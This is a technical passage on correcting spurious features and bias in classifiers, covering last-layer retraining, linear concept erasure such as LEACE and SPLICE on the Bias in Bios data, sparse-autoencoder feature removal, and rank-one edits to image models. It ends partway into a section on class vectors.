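In Alavi's simplified linear model, removing another spurious feature can lower accuracy for particular groups but never lowers worst-group accuracy. He found the same pattern in real photographs when he added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second spurious feature and retrained the whole network on images with one or both features randomised. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds where only the watermark was misleading, and randomising the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, 85.8% with the watermark randomised, and 98.2% with both randomised.

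An incomplete correction is often still worth making, but an editor should check every combination of clues, not only the worst, and that requires knowing what the clues are. Li and colleagues found that classifiers trained on ImageNet associate a Chinese watermark with cardboard boxes, apparently because many of the training photos of boxes carry one. Balancing ImageNet for backgrounds would not have fixed this. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%.

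Their own remedy fits several last layers, each on images with one kind of clue altered, and another classifier sets each layer's weight for a new image. With the other layers frozen, this reduced the loss caused by the watermark from 25.4 points to 6.2 and also reduced reliance on texture and background. The editor still has to name the clues in advance.

### Refitting without group labels

Last-layer retraining needs held-out images with group labels, which identify both the bird and the background. Several later methods refit the layer without group labels, and some researchers reported gains even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately in the training and refitting sets.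 Refitting clearly helped only when the refitting set was more balanced than the training set, and it hurt when the refitting set was less balanced.

They explain the earlier gains the same way. On Waterbirds, researchers had refitted the last layer on images from the official validation set, which has more balanced backgrounds than the training set. On CelebA, their method of balancing the two classes had weakened the original network, so refitting had more to repair.

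Automatic feature reweighting, a 2023 method, balances the groups indirectly. It gives each held-out image a weight proportional to

e^(−γ × p)

where p is the original classifier's score for the correct class and γ is a setting the editor chooses. If γ is 4, an image with a score of 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with a score of 0.9. Many of the low-scoring images have mismatched backgrounds, so the weighting makes up for their small number. It presumably also gives extra weight to mislabelled images, which Waterbirds is known to contain. And as Alavi points out, the method still uses group labels to choose its settings.

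Alavi's own method uses the classifier's mistakes to look for the spurious feature. One AI model captions images that the classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, as well as images it gets right with high confidence. A language model then compares the captions and suggests possible spurious features, such as "forest background", which the method tests by altering images. It correctly identified the background as the spurious feature in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA.

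Using that knowledge was harder. When the method could swap Waterbirds backgrounds exactly, retraining the whole network on the altered images gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.5%, slightly above last-layer retraining. With edits from an image generator, which often failed to change the background, it reached only 80.0%. On CelebA, retraining with generated edits did no better than standard training.

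If group labels are available, the groups don't have to be exactly equal. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated the accuracy of an idealised classifier with two features for more than 117,000 different mixes of the four groups. An equal mix gave an average accuracy across the groups of 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes, some of them very uneven, gave at least 91.8%. They report similar results for refitting the last layer on Waterbirds and CelebA. Hill and colleagues found a language dataset where worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. An editor who has only a few dozen images of water birds on land may therefore not need to throw away most of the other images, although step 3 of the original procedure requires it.

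### When the last layer is not enough

Sometimes a single feature mixes the bird with the background. Many image networks produce grids of numbers, each showing where a certain pattern appears in the image, and then average each grid into a single feature. If one grid responds to both feathers and ripples on water, the average combines them. Reducing that feature's weight to suppress the ripples also reduces the influence of the feathers.

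Chew and Wang measured this mixing in *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026), using images that combine a digit with a harder picture that determines the label. They replaced one part of an image at a time and recorded how much the output changed. With standard training, the harder picture accounted for 69.9% of the total change. Refitting the last layer raised this to 81.6%, compared with 95.6% for a network trained on images where the digits were uninformative.

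Before the averaging step, the patterns for the digit and the picture were still separate, at different positions in the same grid. Chew and Wang therefore replaced the plain average with a weighted one that can favour useful positions, and trained it together with the last layer on the same kind of balanced images. The share rose to 95.2%. This should work best when the object and the misleading clue are in different places, and would probably help less with clues such as a colour tint over the whole picture.

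Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit when they refitted the last layer to reduce a classifier's reliance on texture. When an object's shape and texture conflict, a standard ImageNet classifier goes by shape only 21.4% of the time. Refitting the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with refitting and to 60.3% with full training.

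In other cases the network never learns the right features. Alavi trained a network from scratch on cats and dogs, and refitting only its last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. For the watermarked birds, the network started from ImageNet weights, and the figures were 95.7% and 98.2%.

*Freeze then Train* (2022) gives a theoretical condition for this failure. Standard training learns the features that define the class only if they predict the label much more reliably than spurious features do. Otherwise, it can leave the network with worse features than it had after pretraining. Waterbirds may be a favourable case because bird species are fairly easy to see. A faint sign of disease next to an obvious hospital marker would be harder. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly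 Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) and concluded that it can improve accuracy in the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious features.

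## Removing gender from an occupation classifier

An editor can try to remove the unwanted information from the features instead of refitting the last layer. Much of this research concerns gender and uses Bias in Bios, a set of online biographies labelled by occupation.

### The biographies

For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The classifier has to predict each person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which states the occupation. Recruiters could use such a classifier to find candidates. The researchers inferred each person's gender from the pronouns and recorded it only as male or female.

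Their simplest classifier's only input was which words appear in a biography. It correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but 11.6% of those it correctly identified, so a recruiter relying on it would see a pool even more male than the profession. Across occupations, the smaller the share of women, the further their true positive rate tended to fall below men's (a correlation of 0.85).

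To remove signs of gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mr", then trained new classifiers on the remaining text. Accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps shrank, but the correlation fell only to 0.74. They also trained classifiers to predict gender from the scrubbed text, using a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. These classifiers were right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

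The words that most strongly indicated gender included "women", "husband" and "mother". After the pronouns were removed, a neural network trained to predict occupation gave more weight to "women". Deleting every word that correlates with gender isn't feasible, because there are too many and some are also evidence about the job. For example, a doctor who writes about "women" may specialise in women's health.

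### Projecting gender out

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, edit the features instead of the text. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the features. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Remove the part of every feature vector x that lies along w:

   x′ = x − w × (w·x) ÷ (w·w)

Here w·x means multiplying the matching entries of w and x and adding the products. Now w·x′ is always zero, so this gender classifier gives everyone the same score.
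3. Train a new gender classifier on the edited features and repeat, until no linear classifier predicts gender better than always guessing the more common one.
4. Refit the last layer to predict occupation from the edited features.

In an invented example, a network has two features. The first is +1 for a nurse and −1 for a surgeon, and the second is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. Half the people are nurses, 80% of the nurses are women, and 80% of the surgeons are men.

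| Biography | Share of all | Original features | After round 1 | After round 2 | After LEACE (below) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 40% | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| Male nurse | 10% | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1.6, 0) |
| Female surgeon | 10% | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1.6, 0) |
| Male surgeon | 40% | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.4, 0) |

The first gender classifier uses only the second feature, so w is (0, 1) and the projection sets that feature to zero. But the occupation feature still predicts gender correctly 80% of the time, so the second round removes it too, leaving both features at zero.

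To avoid this, Ravfogel and colleagues refined the procedure so that each round trains the gender classifier only on people from one randomly chosen occupation. Among nurses, the first feature is always 1, so it can't help predict gender, and the procedure would stop after round 1. They used this version on the biographies, with three kinds of features. The gap below is the difference in true positive rates between women and men, combined over all occupations as a root mean square.

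| Features | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which words appear | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Word vectors (FastText) | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| A language model (BERT) | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

The gap roughly halved for the last two, but accuracy fell by more than 5 points. The BERT version took 300 rounds, each removing another direction from the features, so some loss of accuracy isn't surprising.

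Learning the directions from data works better than choosing them by hand. In a separate test on word vectors, a linear classifier could still tell male-associated from female-associated words with 80.7% accuracy after researchers removed ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she". Removing ten learned directions instead reduced its accuracy to 54.4%.

### LEACE: one step with the least change

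Removing hundreds of directions is unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, 2022) compared 35 rounds of nullspace projection on word vectors with a single projection along the difference between the group averages. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

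Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one step is enough. A linear predictor can't do better than a constant guess exactly when the average feature vector is the same for women and men. "Better" here means a lower loss, for any convex loss function, which includes the ones that developers normally use to train linear classifiers. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the features as little as possible, measured by the mean squared change. For two groups the formula is

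r(x) = x − d × (dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)) ÷ (dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d)

where d is the difference between the two groups' averages, m is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. In the example, this amounts to subtracting 0.6 times the gender feature from the occupation feature and then setting the gender feature to zero. The women's average is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−1.6) = 0, and so is the men's.

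On BERT features of the biographies, LEACE reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the researchers refitted the occupation classifier on the edited features, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap grew back to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the reduction. Ravfogel and colleagues also refitted their classifier, and their gap stayed at 0.095. The set-ups differ, but one likely reason their gap stayed smaller is that they removed gender within each occupation, while LEACE removed it only across the whole dataset.

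### What linear erasure leaves behind

The guarantee covers only linear predictors. In the last column of the table, only women have the values 0.4 and −1.6, and only men have 1.6 and −0.4, so a rule with several cut-offs recovers everyone's gender. Ravfogel and colleagues found that after their projection, a linear classifier guessed the gender association of word vectors with 49.3% accuracy, but a small neural network reached 85.0%.

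The guarantee also doesn't cover accuracy. Guessing "woman" whenever the LEACE value is above zero is correct 80% of the time because most nurses are women. No edit can prevent this and still let the classifier tell nurses from surgeons.

Gender can also remain readable within an occupation. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equalising the average scores of women and men must either remove the linear signal for occupation or leave gender readable within occupations. LEACE equalises these averages. But more of the women are nurses, so if nurses still score higher than surgeons on average, women must score lower than men in at least one of the two occupations for the overall averages to match. A lender faces essentially the same conflict, between demographic parity and equalized odds, when two groups repay at different rates.

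The example also shows the cost. Female nurses and male surgeons, who make up 80% of the people, were 2 apart and are now only 0.8 apart. Male nurses and female surgeons are now 3.2 apart. Real features are noisy, so a classifier would make more mistakes on the common cases and would recognise male nurses more reliably than female ones, the reverse of the original bias. Under simplifying assumptions, He and colleagues show that the distance between the common cases shrinks by a factor of

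1 − (share of women who are nurses − share of men who are nurses)

which here is 1 − (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4.

Their remedy, task-conditional LEACE, removes only the differences between women and men within each occupation. In the example, it would delete the gender feature and leave the occupation feature alone. They tested it on faces and chest X-rays, not biographies. On the X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Task-conditional LEACE recovered most of the performance that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and it kept the leakage of chest-tube information within each diagnosis close to LEACE's level.

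### How much real evidence goes too

Ravfogel and colleagues varied the correlation using tweets labelled as happy or sad, written in African American or Standard American English. They then removed the information about the writer's race. When both varieties were equally common among happy and sad tweets, this lowered accuracy only slightly, from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 67% and reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.45 to 0.15.

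The edit should cause some of that 17-point loss, because the original classifier used race as a clue to mood. But a classifier that couldn't gain from this clue reached 76% on the evenly mixed tweets, so roughly half of the loss probably came from removing real evidence about mood.

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) tried to protect that evidence. Their method, SPLICE, equalises the group averages as LEACE does but also keeps the covariance between the features and the task label unchanged. They used it to remove gender from a classifier that identifies professors' biographies. As the correlation between gender and being a professor rose, SPLICE kept more accuracy than LEACE, both overall and in the worst group.

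They also proved that if the editor refits the last layer without penalizing large weights, every method that erases the same direction leads to identical predictions. The choice between LEACE and SPLICE therefore matters only if the editor refits with such a penalty or leaves the last layer unchanged.

In a test of the second kind, they edited language models that choose between "he" and "she" after a job title, to remove stereotypes (plumbers are men) but keep facts (a waitress is a woman). In Llama 3 8B before editing, a one-unit rise in a job's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98, and a one-unit rise in its factual score by 19.0. LEACE reduced these multipliers to 0.88 and 7.7, so it removed the stereotype along with much of the factual knowledge. SPLICE reduced them to 0.82 and 13.4.

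Hiding gender from nonlinear classifiers as well reduces occupation accuracy even more. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method that keeps a chosen number of dimensions and tries to make the whole distribution of features match between women and men. With 200 dimensions left, a classifier could correctly guess gender from a biography 56.8% of the time and occupation 68.5% of the time. With 50 left, gender accuracy fell 2.8 points to 54.0%, and occupation accuracy fell 14.3 points to 54.2%.

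### Switching off sparse features

All these methods need gender labels, and they work badly if gender and occupation always go together. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHIFT for that case. A person examines the features the classifier relies on and switches off those unrelated to the job.

This requires features that a person can read, which individual neurons rarely are. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations (the numbers the layer computes) as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

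activations ≈ f₁ × v₁ + f₂ × v₂ + … + a constant

Each v is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of that sparse feature in the current text. For any one text, most of the strengths are zero. A person can often tell what a sparse feature stands for by reading the passages where it is strongest. SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each sparse feature were zero, and list the influential ones.
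2. Have a person inspect each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier a little further on the original data.

Marks and colleagues tested this on a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so nothing in the data indicated whether the task was about occupation or gender. LEACE would be useless on such data, because erasing gender would erase occupation too. Step 1 found 67 influential sparse features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words.

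The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Gender" below is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so 50% is ideal.

| Method | Occupation | Gender | Worst group, occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
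| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 sparse features off, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT corrected about 70% of the original errors, or 82% with further training, and nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. The concept bottleneck, which gives the classifier only measures of how closely a text matches a list of named concepts, did less well. Choosing sparse features by human judgement worked as well on average as choosing them with balanced data, and better for the worst group. Switching off neurons worked much worse, even when balanced data was used to choose them.

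This is an impressive result for an edit made without any counterexamples, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers had created the confusion themselves, so they knew to look for gender, although the method doesn't require knowing this in advance. Nursing and academia are also easy to tell apart. A person would face harder choices about words such as "women" when separating surgeons from physicians. The autoencoders also failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and nobody could inspect that part.

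### Are sparse features better than simpler methods?

Later researchers turned SHIFT into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge with a language model, or with a classifier trained to detect gender, and scores the result as

(accuracy after − accuracy before) ÷ (accuracy when trained on the right labels − accuracy before)

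By this formula, Marks and colleagues' edit without further training scores 0.86. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of the test in a suite run on more than 200 autoencoders. A design called Matryoshka did best at separating concepts such as gender and profession. The paper also reports that simpler baseline methods beat sparse autoencoders on several of the suite's tasks.

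Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the gender-removal score is unreliable. On a widely used autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B, the score averaged only 0.17 with ten sparse features switched off and 0.35 with 500. With ten switched off, the score fell during training for two of four autoencoders, as if they were getting worse. On artificial data where the true features are known, better autoencoders tended to score lower when many features were switched off. Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using the score to compare autoencoders. This weakens claims that newer autoencoders remove gender more cleanly, but it doesn't undermine the professor-and-nurse result, which rests on accuracy in a balanced test.

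*Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that correlated features break autoencoders whose dictionaries are too small. Gender and nursing are correlated, so a sparse feature that looks like "nursing" may also carry some gender information. An editor who has gender labels should probably start with a linear method that works within each occupation, since it takes little compute and has a clear guarantee. Sparse features look more useful when nobody has labels or knows what the unwanted clue is.

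### Subtracting the biased rule from the output

A customer who sees only a classifier's scores can't use any of these methods. Zhang, Lu and Sang (2024), in *Inference-Time Rule Eraser*, leave the model alone and correct its output. They start from Bayes' theorem, where y is the class, x is the input and b is the attribute that shouldn't matter:

p(y | x, b) = p(x | y, b) × p(y | b) ÷ p(x | b)

They attribute the bias to p(y | b), the frequency of each class among people with attribute b in the training data. In fair data with k classes, this frequency would be 1/k for everyone. They correct for this by dividing each class's score by p(y | b) and rescaling, which is the same as subtracting log p(y | b) from the logit.

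Suppose a classifier gives a woman's biography 0.6 for nurse and 0.4 for surgeon, and 80% of the women in its training data were nurses and 20% were surgeons. Dividing each score by that occupation's share of the women gives 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 for nurse and 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2 for surgeon. These rescale to 27% and 73%, so the prediction changes to surgeon.

The customer doesn't know p(y | b), so Zhang and colleagues estimate it from a small labelled set. For each example, they average the model's log scores with its log scores for same-gender examples from every other class. The evidence for the different classes should roughly cancel, leaving the part that depends on gender. They then train a small "patch" model to predict this part from the input alone, so new inputs need no gender label.

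They tested the method on seven datasets, mostly of images and none of biographies, and report that it reduced bias more than methods that retrain the model with fairness constraints. With two occupations, the correction is equivalent to setting the cut-off for "nurse" at 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, and the patch model has to guess which group each person belongs to.

The correction would also need a change before being used on all 28 occupations. Setting every class's frequency to 1/k removes the influence of gender, but it also removes the differences in how common the occupations are. Professors outnumber rappers in the data by 84 to 1, so the corrected classifier would probably label far too many people as rappers. Dividing by p(y | b) ÷ p(y) instead would correct for gender and keep the overall frequency of each occupation.

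## Teaching an image classifier to treat snow as road

Unlike erasing gender, which removes information from a classifier's features, a rank-one edit keeps the information and changes how one layer responds to it. Santurkar and colleagues applied this kind of edit to image classifiers in 2021. One network they edited struggled to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. Few training photographs show buses or scooters on snow, but many pictures of snowploughs and skis do include snow, so the network can mistake a bus on a snowy road for a snowplough. Using a single doctored photograph, they changed one layer so that it responds to snow as it does to road.

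### Rewriting an image generator

The method comes from work on networks that generate pictures. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) let a user copy an object from one generated picture, paste it into another, and mark a few similar places where the change should also apply. Their method then alters one layer of the network so that all new pictures follow the rule. After a user pasted a hat onto one horse and marked the heads of four others, the generator put hats on horses in many poses, although its training pictures contained no horses with hats. Each edit took about eight seconds.

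They compared this with fine-tuning on the same examples. In one test, the edit had to replace the domes on generated churches with spires:

| Method | Dome area changed | Change to the rest of the picture (0 = none) |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted edit to one layer | 92.0% | 0.02 |
| Unrestricted change to one layer | 80.7% | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 41.2% | 0.36 |

Fine-tuning made slightly more faces smile than the edit did (85.8% against 84.4%, compared with 78.4% for the original generator), but it altered the rest of the picture ten times as much. Bau and colleagues attribute this to the number of weights that fine-tuning can change, which lets a network memorise the examples without learning a general rule. They restrict their edit to one or a few directions in a single layer (the spire edit used ten).

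### A layer as a memory

At each position in an image, a layer receives a list of numbers, which Bau and colleagues call a key, and computes another list, the value. In the simplest case, the value is Wk, where k is the key and W is the layer's weight matrix. Similar things in different pictures tend to produce similar keys, so one can think of the layer as a memory that stores a value for each kind of content, and of an edit as overwriting one entry.

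Suppose the editor wants the key k∗ to produce a new value v∗. Many matrices W′ would do this, and the best one changes the values for existing keys as little as possible:

minimise the sum of ‖W′kᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² over all existing keys kᵢ

subject to W′k∗ = v∗

Let C be the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ over the existing keys. This matrix records how common and how large each entry of the keys is, and which entries occur together. The standard method for minimising under a constraint (Lagrange multipliers) gives

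(W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ

where Λ is a column vector still to be found. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C gives the edit:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

The change is one column vector times one row vector, which makes it a rank-one edit. Putting this W′ into the constraint gives

Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) ÷ (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

and the value for any other key k therefore shifts by

(v∗ − Wk∗) × (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) ÷ (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The first bracket is the change the editor asked for. The rest is a single number, the share of that change that also applies to key k. It is 1 for k∗ and 0 for a key that is unrelated to k∗ in this sense. In LEACE, a ratio of the same form determines how much of the gender difference to subtract from each person's features.

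### Who bears the side effects

In an invented example, each key has two numbers, the first for road and the second for snow. A bare road is (1, 0), a ski slope is (0, 1), and a snowy road is (1, 1). The layer's second output represents "drivable surface". The editor wants that output to rise by 1 for a snowy road, so k∗ = (1, 1) and the desired change in the layer's output is (0, 1).

If C is the identity matrix, road and snow are equally common. Then k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ = 2, and the bare road and the ski slope each receive half of the change. If road is nine times as common as snow, C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. Then C⁻¹k∗ = (1/9, 1) and k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ = 10/9, so the bare road receives (1/9) ÷ (10/9) = 0.1 of the change and the ski slope receives 1 ÷ (10/9) = 0.9.

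| Key | Shift if road and snow are equally common | Shift if road is nine times as common |
|---|---|---|
| Snowy road (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Bare road (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ski slope (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The side effects add up to 1 in both cases because the layer is linear and the key for a snowy road is the sum of the other two. C only determines how the formula divides them, with the smaller share going to whichever input is more common. With nine bare roads for every ski slope, the uneven split gives a total squared change of 9 × 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.9, compared with 2.5 for an even split.

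This is a sensible way to protect average accuracy, but it does most of its damage to rare inputs that resemble the target. After the edit, a ski slope gives the later layers a "drivable surface" signal almost as strong as the one the editor wanted to add for a snowy road. Real keys have hundreds of entries, which makes it easier for the formula to separate different kinds of content, so the effect should usually be milder.

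After multiplying by a matrix, real layers also rescale the results and set negative numbers to zero, so no exact formula gives Λ. Bau and colleagues keep the row vector C⁻¹k∗ and find Λ by adjusting it repeatedly, as in ordinary training. A road covers many positions in a picture, each with its own key, and the method summarises these keys in a single direction. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) starts from the same constrained problem and adds a way to choose which layer to edit.

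### One doctored photograph

A person editing a generator can paste in the desired result, but nobody knows what numbers a classifier's middle layers ought to produce for a snowy road. Santurkar and colleagues get them from a pair of pictures:

1. Take a photograph of a vehicle on an ordinary road. They used a police van.
2. Make a copy in which a snow texture covers the road.
3. Run both pictures through the network up to the chosen layer. The snowy copy supplies the keys, and the original supplies the values.
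4. Apply a rank-one edit so that the layer produces the original's values from the snowy copy's keys.

The edit only makes the layer respond to the snowy picture as it did to the original one, and doesn't use the label "police van".

They tried this on VGG16, an older image network that classifies 73.7% of ImageNet's test images correctly. To test the edit, they collected real Flickr photographs of racing cars, army tanks, fire engines, car wheels, traffic lights, school buses and motor scooters on snow, with about 20 of each except traffic lights, for which they found only nine. The edit substantially reduced the network's errors on these photographs, while fine-tuning on the same doctored picture didn't help.

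This is good evidence of generalisation, because the correction carried over from an artificial picture of one class to real pictures of seven others. The researchers also took the settings for the edit from earlier tests instead of tuning them on the snow photographs. But the test was small, with about 130 photographs of seven classes.

As a side effect, the edit lowered accuracy on the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, from 92.27% (227 correct predictions) to 91.05% (224).

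Three extra mistakes are too few to estimate the rate of damage well. It could plausibly be from 0.3% to 3.5% of snowy images. The average also mixes pictures in which snow is incidental background with pictures in which it helps to identify the object. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so if all three mistakes were on snowploughs, accuracy on that class would have fallen by 6 points.

### A mug labelled "iPod"

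The second test used CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, which classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. Santurkar and colleagues photographed a teapot, a mug, a flower pot, a roll of toilet paper, a vase and a wine bottle. When they stuck a piece of paper with the handwritten word "iPod" on each object, CLIP classified all six as iPods. It classified all six correctly when the paper was blank, so the word caused the errors.

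They edited one layer so that it would treat the word as blank paper, using one example, and compared the result with two kinds of fine-tuning. Local fine-tuning changes the weights of the same layer, and global fine-tuning changes that layer and everything after it. With a teapot as the example, the results were:

| Method | Labelled objects classified correctly | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-one edit | 6 of 6 | None |
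| Global fine-tuning | 5 of 6 | Vase classified as a teapot |
| Local fine-tuning | 3 of 6 | Mug, toilet paper and vase still classified as iPods |

Global fine-tuning also made CLIP much worse at recognising real iPods, while the edit did little harm to ordinary images.

The vase result suggests why fine-tuning generalises badly from one example. Fine-tuning trains the network to classify a picture containing the word "iPod" as a teapot. The network can learn to do this either by ignoring the word or by treating it as evidence for teapots. The rank-one edit rules out the second solution because it specifies how the layer should respond to the word without specifying a class. However, the test included only five objects besides the teapot, and the comparison between the edit and global fine-tuning depends on one vase. The test also used only one word, so it doesn't show whether a label reading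 "pizza" would still fool the edited model.

### Hundreds of repainted pictures

Two hand-picked cases can't show how often such edits work, so Santurkar and colleagues also built a large artificial test. Other networks located things such as grass, roads and wheels in test images, and a style-transfer program repainted them in one of eight styles, including snow, wood, graffiti and fur. The researchers kept only the combinations where the repainted thing appeared in at least 20% of the images of at least three classes and repainting it lowered accuracy on those images by at least 15%.

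For each combination, they edited the classifier with three or ten images from a single class, all repainted in one texture. They then tested it on new images from that class and from other classes, with both the same texture and new textures. They used the same editing images for fine-tuning.

Both methods corrected many errors in the class that supplied the examples, even with new textures. The difference was in the other classes. There the edits still corrected some errors, whereas fine-tuning usually made the classifier worse. The pattern held for two network designs trained on ImageNet and two trained on Places, a collection of scenes. One of their examples, in which VGG16 had to cope with snow in place of grass, shows the size of the difference:

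| Method | Test images corrected | Test images newly wrong | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one edit | 32.9% | 7.2% | 59.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.1% | 11.3% | 85.6% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 150 images. If so, the edit corrected about 50 predictions and introduced 11 new errors, while fine-tuning corrected 5 and introduced 18.

### What a quarter of a point allows

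These comparisons include only settings that lowered accuracy on the ordinary test images by at most 0.25 percentage points. That sounds negligible, but on ImageNet's 50,000 test images it allows

0.0025 × 50,000 = 125 more errors

on top of the 13,150 or so that VGG16 already makes. In the grass example, the edit fixed about 39 more repainted images than it broke. If it used the whole allowance, it would add about three times as many errors on ordinary pictures. This is only a rough comparison, because the researchers made the repainted images themselves and nobody knows how often a deployed classifier would meet such pictures. Somebody running cameras in northern Sweden might gladly accept the trade, but in Singapore it would be a pure loss.

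The drop in accuracy was probably smaller than the limit. In a related comparison of edits made with different numbers of examples, VGG16's average accuracy after editing was roughly 73.5% to 73.6%, which means 50 to 100 extra errors.

Two design choices make the method look slightly easier and safer than it would be in practice. The researchers chose the layer and other settings using 30% of the repainted images for each combination. An editor with only three examples wouldn't have these images, although the snow and "iPod" tests suggest that settings can carry over from one problem to another. If every setting broke the 0.25-point limit, the researchers left the classifier unchanged, which keeps the most damaging edits out of the averages. They treated fine-tuning the same way, so the comparison between the two methods is still fair.

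### Which parts of the method matter

Santurkar and colleagues also removed or varied parts of the method one at a time. Without the rank-one restriction, the edits corrected far fewer errors, both in the class that supplied the examples and in others. This agrees with what Bau and colleagues found for generators, and it suggests that besides limiting side effects, the restriction stops the layer from fitting the few examples too closely.

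More examples improved the edit's results in all classes, but improved fine-tuning's results only in the class the examples came from. Editing later layers worked better than editing earlier ones. Results also improved when the edit had to reproduce the original values across the whole picture and not only where the snow was, probably because including the rest of the picture helps keep the edit from changing other things.

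The method needs some adjustment for newer networks. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds a copy of its input to its output, which can cancel an edit made inside the block. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited only the last layer of a block. Vision transformers also contain attention modules, which pass information between patches of the image. Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025) found in *Model Editing for Vision Transformers* that these modules influence predictions more than the layers that editors usually change. Rank-one edits have also become common in language models, and *SALVE* (2025) adapts ROME, one of the best-known versions, back to images as a baseline for its own method.

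### Somebody has to choose the rule

Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't determine which rules are wrong. A person has to decide that the network should treat snow as road, and that decision isn't right for every class. Snow is evidence that a picture shows a snowmobile, a dog sled or a pair of skis, and the edit weakens that evidence.

Their large test mostly avoids this difficulty. Before running it, they checked the combinations by hand and removed those in which the repainted thing was essential to the class, such as "dog" for a terrier. This was reasonable, since a network can't be expected to tell a terrier from a poodle after both have been repainted. But it means the results only cover edits to rules that a person had already judged dispensable, and an editor who judges badly should expect more side effects.

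An editor also cannot predict the side effects from the formula, the way a doctor can with the asthma term in an additive model. The formula shows which keys will shift and by how much, but the editor must test the classifier to see which predictions change.

### Editing one class at a time

Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, avoid some of these side effects by aiming each edit at a class instead of a visual feature. Their method starts from a network that developers have trained on general images and then fine-tuned for a particular task. The Class Vector for class c is

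κ(c) = average features of class c after fine-tuning − average features of class c before it

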